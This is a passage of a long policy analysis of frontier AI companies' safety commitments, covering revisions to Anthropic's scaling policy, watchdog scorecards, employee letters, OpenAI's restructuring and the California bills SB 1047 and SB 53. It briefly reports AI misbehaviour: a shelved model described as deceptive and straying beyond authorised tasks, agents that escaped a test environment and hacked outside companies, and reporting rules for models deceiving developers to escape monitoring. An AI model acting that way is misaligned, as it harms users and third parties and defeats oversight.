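Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay both concern a "highly capable" model, which it defines for now as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

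These conditions leave a large gap. Neither promise applies if three companies reach this level within a few months of each other and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. The pressure to hurry would also be greatest in that situation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

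In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It already had that freedom, since a company doesn't need a policy in order to stop. The old promise was meant to give the company less choice about stopping.

How much was lost depends on how firm the old promise had been. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also say that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the promise was binding, which is why some felt deceived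 when Anthropic dropped it.

The log also lists smaller changes. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. The argument is reasonable, but a standard does not constrain a company much if the company changes it just as it starts to apply.

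On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace a junior researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed the threshold based on that ability. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had been pressing for the change for about a year, so Opus 4.6 was probably not the cause. Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although by its own assessment the policy did not yet require one. Still, it removed the threshold at about the time it was finding it hard to show that the model had not reached it.

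### Does competition defeat promises that only one company makes?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one stops to build better safeguards while the others carry on, the careless ones set the pace. The company that stopped loses revenue, influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. By this reasoning, a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

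Karnofsky also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty inside the company, because a finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as having felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models fell short of the thresholds. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable judgements. But people have a reason not to see that a rule applies when following it would be very expensive, and in all these companies the organisation that runs the tests also bears the cost.

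Anthropic (2026), in the post introducing version 3.0 of its safety policy, also wrote that the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The company had hoped that governments would step in by the time models became so dangerous, but they had not.

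Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the outcome in July 2024. They wrote, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the investors and computing suppliers who provide the money will not accept safety commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company that starts out caring about safety must act to maximise profit, or it loses the resources it needs to stay at the frontier.

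Hermle and Leicht correctly predicted that Anthropic would drop its promise. It is less clear whether they were right about the reason, since a company worried about its investors and one worried about the world would both have dropped the promise, and both would have publicly cited concern for the world. Their prediction also does not quite fit the timing, because Anthropic dropped the promise before it had blocked a release, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced on, had not yet arisen.

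Even if Anthropic is sincere, the competition argument has a weakness, which is that every developer can use it. Each can believe that it is more careful than its rivals and that stopping would hand them the lead. If they all act on that belief, nobody stops, even if they would all have preferred a general pause. The argument also assumes that a pause wouldn't change anyone else's behaviour. Williams and Freund think it might, because a company that gave up revenue would credibly signal danger and could prompt governments to act.

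Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt this. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials were inconclusive, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. A company that paused on evidence like this might persuade few outsiders. A pause after a serious accident, or after a test with an unmistakable result, would be more persuasive.

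If the argument is right, the remedy is a rule that binds all the companies at once. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down unless regulators acted. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation than it had.

Williams and Freund set out three options for Anthropic's unworkable promise to pause. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would be harmful. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0, but on reflection they preferred the third option, partly because the new risk reports would explain Anthropic's decisions to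 go ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more critical of the change but agreed that breaking commitments officially now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later.

That is a fair defence of how Anthropic acted, particularly compared with OpenAI's clarification on release day. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons when no particular model depended on them, and critics could dispute both. But openness about the change doesn't replace the deterrent that the old promise provided. Williams and Freund point out that releasing a dangerous model in breach of a pause commitment would have been a scandal, while releasing it with a report that calls the risk high and justifies going ahead would be much less of one. They also worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing similar reports. The reports also rest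 largely on Anthropic's own account, since version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

The safety promises that failed under competition were mostly those that would have required a company to delay a release or forgo it. Anthropic and OpenAI kept promises that still allowed them to release their models. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has kept them running since May 2025 with what it considers a reasonable burden. OpenAI added misuse safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because of a rating that it could have made a case for avoiding.

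### Two models that companies held back

Some companies have nevertheless held back releases. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

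This is good evidence against the claim that a frontier developer will always release what it has built. OpenAI gave up a planned flagship in a crowded market, over a kind of risk that critics had accused it of neglecting in February. The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had some commercial reason to withhold the model, since customers do not want an agent that deceives them or does things they have not asked for. A harder test would be a model that customers liked and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

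Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April 2026 came closer to that, because many customers would have paid for a model so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic imposed it less than two months after arguing that it could not promise to hold back alone. These positions are consistent, because a company can decline to bind itself and still choose restraint in a particular case. Restricting access also gives up less than pausing, since Anthropic could go on developing the model and working with selected organisations.

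Anthropic's written policy does not appear to have required it to withhold Mythos from the public. The thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. Williams and Freund note that the rewrite removed the old policy's references to cyber operations. Anthropic therefore seems to have withheld Mythos by choice, and could have chosen to release it.

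## How do campaigners, employees and legislators press the companies?

Campaigners, employees and individual legislators can embarrass a frontier developer, reveal what happens inside it, or persuade an official with legal power to act, but they cannot give it orders. Embarrassed companies have mostly responded by explaining themselves and disclosing more. The largest concession came from OpenAI, after nonprofits petitioned two state attorneys general who could obstruct a restructuring it wanted. When a company changed something after a campaign, it is usually hard to show that the campaign was the reason, because new laws were arriving at the same time.

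### Watchdogs and scorecards

The Midas Project, the watchdog that in February 2026 accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, compares companies' promises with their conduct, publishes the mismatches and asks the companies to explain them. In February 2025, it reported that most of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of their promise (The Midas Project, 2025). The test was strict, since a company failed if its published framework left out even one required element.

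Companies do answer the group's questions. Google mentioned its additional evaluations of Deep Think only when the group asked a second time, though nothing suggests that the questions changed how Google tested the model. OpenAI denied the February accusation and faced another in September, when the group said the company had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

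xAI's conduct is harder to interpret. It replaced its draft framework with a fuller one six months after the Midas Project criticised it, but the EU had published its Code of Practice the month before, and California was debating SB 53. Any of the three could have been the reason.

Scorecards grade many companies against one list of criteria, so that customers, investors and job applicants can compare them. The best known is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, FLI staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best from A to F, weighting the indicators as they saw fit,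 and FLI averaged the grades.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, looks at much less material in much more detail. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) covers only the safety frameworks of twelve companies and scores each on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it and 100% if the framework fulfils it to the highest standard.

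The table compares the two sets of results. "Existential safety" is FLI's term for how well a company has prepared to control future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. SaferAI did not score the four companies that had no framework.

| Company | FLI overall | FLI safety frameworks | FLI current harms | FLI existential safety | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | 34% |
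| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | F | 21% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- | D- | C- | F | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | F | – |
| xAI | F | D | F | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | – |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | – |

The median score in SaferAI's ratings was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are for the companies' 2025 frameworks, before Anthropic rewrote its own, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best existing text on every criterion, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything.

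Both scorers have potential conflicts of interest. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which SaferAI then ranked third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed its role, and the result may simply mean that its advice was good by its own criteria. FLI gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that FLI organised and that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of FLI's seven graders runs Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws.

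FLI can show one direct effect, which is that companies answered survey questions in writing that they would not have answered otherwise. In December 2025 it announced that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Five of the nine companies also replied in 2026, although xAI stopped taking part.

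There is little sign that the grades have made companies safer. Of the eight companies that FLI graded in both December 2025 and summer 2026, Meta's grade rose, three stayed the same and four fell. FLI added two indicators and one grader between the two rounds, so small changes mean little. But its reviewers also found that four companies it was already grading, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on this finding.

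### Do scorecards reward publishing over safety?

A company can raise its score by writing a better document, without changing how it trains or releases its models. As in the study of the White House commitments, a careful company that publishes little scores badly. FLI concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warned that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

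Stelling and colleagues answer that a framework is supposed to let outsiders hold a company to account, and outsiders cannot do that with a plan they have never seen. They therefore chose practices they think every developer should document. An earlier edition of the ratings had also counted research papers and system cards, which favoured companies that publish a lot, so this edition covers only frameworks. A phrase such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

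They accept that their method can overrate a company that makes detailed promises and breaks them. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing its test results. They check whether a framework contains a process but cannot check whether the process is any good. They think only independent audits could show whether a company does more or less than it writes.

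This is a good defence of the scores as a measure of accountability, but not of safety. SaferAI gave its highest score to the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the general promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped within months. The score accurately reflected the policy's text but could not show how long Anthropic would keep it.

FLI's approach partly answers the objection, because its grade for current harms draws partly on tests of how models behave. Meta scores higher than Alibaba Cloud on safety frameworks (C- against D-) but lower on current harms (D- against C-). The two grades would probably not diverge like this if the index measured only what companies publish. But FLI averages them into one overall grade, and most readers will see only that.

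### Letters from legislators

In 2025 campaigners and British parliamentarians publicly pressed Google over a late model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without one. It described the release as experimental and published a short card about three weeks later, with more detail to follow. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt to the development of more powerful models, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. At the end of August it published an open letter from 60 MPs and peers, who accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and asked it to say when it would publish its safety tests in future.

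Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks. Its defence had some basis, since the Seoul text includes a commitment to openness but no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Calling the release experimental is a weaker excuse, because a publicly available model can do harm whatever its label. A report published weeks later cannot help users or officials decide whether the release was wise.

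The letter cannot have caused Google to publish the card, which had already been out for more than four months. At most, it influenced later releases. Gemini 3.1 Pro had its own model card in February 2026, but SB 53 had taken effect by then, which gave Google a legal reason to document new models. Google's handling of Deep Think that same month suggests that any influence the campaign had did not extend to updates.

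A letter from legislators carries an implied threat to legislate. That threat was weak in Britain, where the signatories were a small minority. It was more credible in September 2026, when the lead lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI issued a statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), because they had already shown that they could pass a bill. They called recent behaviour by AI models "a warning shot" and urged frontier developers to coordinate on slowing development until the developers had made progress on safety. The lawmakers described coordination as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, but they could not compel it.

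### Employees

Employees know things that outsiders who grade the companies cannot find out, such as whether a team had time to finish its tests. Companies also depend on a small number of researchers whom rivals want to hire. But staff who speak out risk their jobs, and their contracts may forbid it.

In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, and that existing whistleblower protections were inadequate (The Verge, *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*). Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

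The letter asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

OpenAI made its best-known concession before the letter appeared. In May 2024, after journalists revealed that departing staff could lose their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. SB 53 later gave some employees the right to sue over retaliation. This is similar to what the signatories wanted, but they may not have caused it. Not all companies have followed OpenAI. FLI's reviewers wrote in 2026 that Meta undermined its reasonable whistleblowing policy with its "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

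"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was a far larger and very different letter. It had 1,134 signatories by the end of its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A day later it had more than 1,200, including senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

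The statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warns that automated AI research could improve models faster than people can understand or control them. It says that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder stressed that the letter asks for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. That wording allowed people who disagree about whether to slow down to sign it.

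The letter put little pressure on the signatories' employers and was closer to joint lobbying than to a staff protest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI statement supporting the same aim.

The letter's effect is also hard to isolate. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Either event could have done more than the letter to prompt later moves towards a slowdown. Before the letter appeared, FLI had pointed out that the companies' calls for restraint did not define what would trigger a pause, and that no company had offered to go first. The letter does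 not fill those gaps, though one could reply that the tools it requests would have to come first.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

From 2019, OpenAI's founding nonprofit controlled a commercial subsidiary. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and spend its money on health care, education and science.

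Campaigners objected that OpenAI had promised to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' and was about to remove the body responsible for keeping that promise. They could not sue to enforce a charity's purpose themselves, so they appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights group, wrote to both offices repeatedly. Not For Private Gain, which former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped to organise, sent open letters in April and May 2025 asking the attorneys general to stop the plan.

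In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Negotiations continued until October, when both attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan, on written conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the original proposal with the result:

| Subject | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
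| Does the mission come before profit? | No | Yes, for safety and security decisions only |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |
| OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious rival close to AGI | Not included | Retained as a principle, but not legally binding on the corporation |
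| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI itself | No | No |
| Nonprofit's share of the business | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's name for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The outcome is much stronger than the December plan but weaker than the arrangement in place until 2025, under which the nonprofit managed the business and the mission came before profit in every decision. Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the proposal but still thought it contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

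#### The safety terms and who can enforce them

The most important safety powers belong to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), it can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. This addresses a weakness of ordinary safety frameworks, under which a company that sets its thresholds too high has no other reason to stop. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the corporation, but may attend its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

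The agreement also requires senior managers to be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.

Only the parties can enforce the agreement, and California's attorney general would take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general can also go to court, and both officials keep the power over charities that they had before the agreement. They could use it, for example, if the nonprofit's directors allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The nonprofits that sued OpenAI and other developers in November 2026 relied on California's laws against unfair business practices.

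The terms let the committee halt a release but do not require it to do so in any defined situation. OpenAI has not published the board resolution that sets out the committee's detailed powers. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board may give up. Almost all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board. Weissman, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business.

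#### Who caused OpenAI to change the plan?

The attorneys general very probably caused OpenAI to abandon its original proposal. The Delaware Department of Justice says that OpenAI did so after "engagement and prompting" from both offices. The department has an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The attorneys general had leverage because they could challenge a transaction that OpenAI wanted to complete.

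The campaigners' contribution is less certain. Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, in response to news of the plan and months before Not For Private Gain's first letter. California's attorney general said in October 2025 his office had been investigating for a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Both offices might have demanded similar terms without a petition. Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over its restructuring, which gave the company another reason to compromise.

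Some evidence suggests that the campaigners had an influence. When OpenAI changed course in May 2025, it said it had listened to civic leaders as well as to the two offices. Many of the final conditions address concerns that Not For Private Gain had raised in its May letter, although charity lawyers could have identified the same problems. Internal memos or emails from the two offices would show whether the letters changed what the offices asked for.

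The campaigners' main demand was that the attorneys general block the restructuring. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a later version that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The attorneys general let the deal go ahead with conditions.

#### The first year of the agreement

OpenAI has met at least one condition on time. It had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, noted that nine of the eleven directors still sat on both boards and judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". California's agreement does not require the nonprofit to give the safety committee proper staff and resources, although the report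 card says it does, so the attorney general would find it hard to enforce such a requirement.

The committee's authority covers the development of models as well as their release, so it had the power to oversee OpenAI's internal testing when the company's agents escaped and attacked other companies in July 2026. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. If so, the committee either missed the problem or did not use its power to stop it.

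## How have companies opposed, shaped and supported safety laws?

Most of the large AI companies opposed or criticised California's first frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, after legislators had removed its audit requirements and cut its maximum fine by 90% to meet objections. Anthropic negotiated over SB 1047 and supported SB 53. In 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside companies, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law, and the heads of several developers endorsed a slowdown. Companies clearly wanted lighter duties for themselves, but there is less evidence that they wanted rules to shut out smaller rivals.

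### SB 1047 and the companies' objections

Under a safety framework, a company decides which of its models are too dangerous to release. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have set a legal standard instead. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later summarised the duties. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, secure the model and be able to shut the whole system down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if its own policy allowed it. An outside auditor would check that the developer had obeyed the law.

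If a model killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could owe a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum penalty was $50 million for a first offence and $150 million for a repeat offence.

The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). The companies' resistance became more visible as the bill moved through the Assembly. An Assembly analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless legislators amended the bill, and Meta as having "concerns". Local News Matters (2024) reported that Meta wrote that the bill would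 "deter AI innovation in California". More than 130 startup founders and the investor Y Combinator warned in a joint letter that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech".

Other companies could let their trade associations oppose the bill for them. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to groups that did, such as TechNet and Chamber of Progress. A company does not necessarily agree with everything its trade group does, so membership is weak evidence of its views.

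OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was largely fair, although OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety plans, because it did not explain why testing a model, or being able to switch it off, would be unreasonable.

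The bill had some support in the industry. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said California should pass it. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also said it should pass.

### Anthropic's amendments

In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised to back it if legislators made all the company's proposed amendments.

Anthropic mainly objected to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". Under the July text, the state could sue a company for an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. It had spent months drafting its own Responsible Scaling Policy, yet found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It warned that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might impose the wrong precautions on every company.

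Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would have to publish a plan and be honest about following it, but would choose what went into it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share legal liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help with an attack, so it should be held responsible for failing to try. It contrasted this with a terrorist planning an attack on a laptop, where the laptop's maker is not to blame because a laptop cannot recognise an attack.

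The proposal would have exposed Anthropic to large claims, which is some evidence that the company was sincere. But liability deters a company only if it believes a disaster could happen and expects to be able to pay for the damage. Anthropic noted that people who doubt catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against it, "at their own peril", but that choice would also endanger everyone else.

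Wiener accepted some of this. *Big Tech wants AI to be regulated* reported that he revised the bill partly on Anthropic's advice and removed criminal penalties for perjury. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the revised bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but said it was not certain. The table shows what became of Anthropic's main requests, through to SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

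| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Dropped, but a new board and an existing agency would share oversight | No new regulator |
| Before any harm, punish only missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Narrowed, but the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm | Fines for breaking duties to publish, report and follow the company's own framework |
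| Count the quality of a company's plan when deciding liability for a catastrophe | Included | Not included |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Not changed | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not changed | Contractors left out |
| Drop the duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Not changed | Not included |

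By 2025, Anthropic had almost everything it had asked for except the liability rule, which would have cost developers the most after a disaster. This does not prove that its letter shaped SB 53, because trade associations wanted many of the same cuts and Newsom had made clear he would not sign a bill like the first one.

### Members of Congress intervene, and Newsom vetoes the bill

On 15 August 2024, eight Democratic members of the House of Representatives from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom encouraging him to veto the bill if it passed in its current form. The other signatories were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. It was unusual for members of Congress to do this about a state bill. The group called the bill "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" (quoted in Roll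 Call, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also opposed it. OpenAI cited both Lofgren and Pelosi in its letter of 21 August.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued in a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly that the tests and standards the bill relied on were too undeveloped to write into law. They feared that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, which small companies and academics depend on. They also argued that a ban in California would not stop someone from publishing such a model in another state, where Californians could still download it. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical materials and equipment.

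The argument about other states is less persuasive for the models the bill covered, because few companies could spend $100 million on training one and most of the leading companies were based in California. The argument that tests were immature is stronger. Anthropic, which wanted legislation, agreed that safety practices were still "the subject of original scientific research".

Lofgren and Eshoo also said they liked the bill's public reporting, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a proposed public computing centre for researchers. SB 53 later included all three, but not the earlier bill's shutdown duty, ban on unreasonably risky releases or audits.

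The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even in low-risk uses. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. But he rejected OpenAI's central argument that California should not regulate the subject, and agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe.

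His first reason is hard to reconcile with his later signing of SB 53. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its full duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so it covers small developers even less than SB 1047 did. The difference is defensible, because a badly chosen threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. But that defense would mean he cared more about how heavy the duties were than about how large the models were.

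Lofgren welcomed the veto. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office.

### How SB 53 shrank

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, favouring transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, on whistleblowers and CalCompute. On 9 July he expanded it to cover safety plans and public reports, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

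The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Unions, the University of California, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project supported it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer listed as a supporter. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Association and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

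The bill at first became stronger. In July an Assembly committee added yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but didn't require them to be able to do so. On 5 September, about a week before the final votes, legislators made a long list of cuts "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis.

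| Subject | Before the September amendments | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who has whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
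| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring | Reportable unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it | Also has to increase catastrophic risk materially |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |

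If foreign spies copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the earlier text would have required the developer to tell the state within 15 days. The final text doesn't count the theft as a critical safety incident until someone has been hurt, although the information would be most useful to the state before then.

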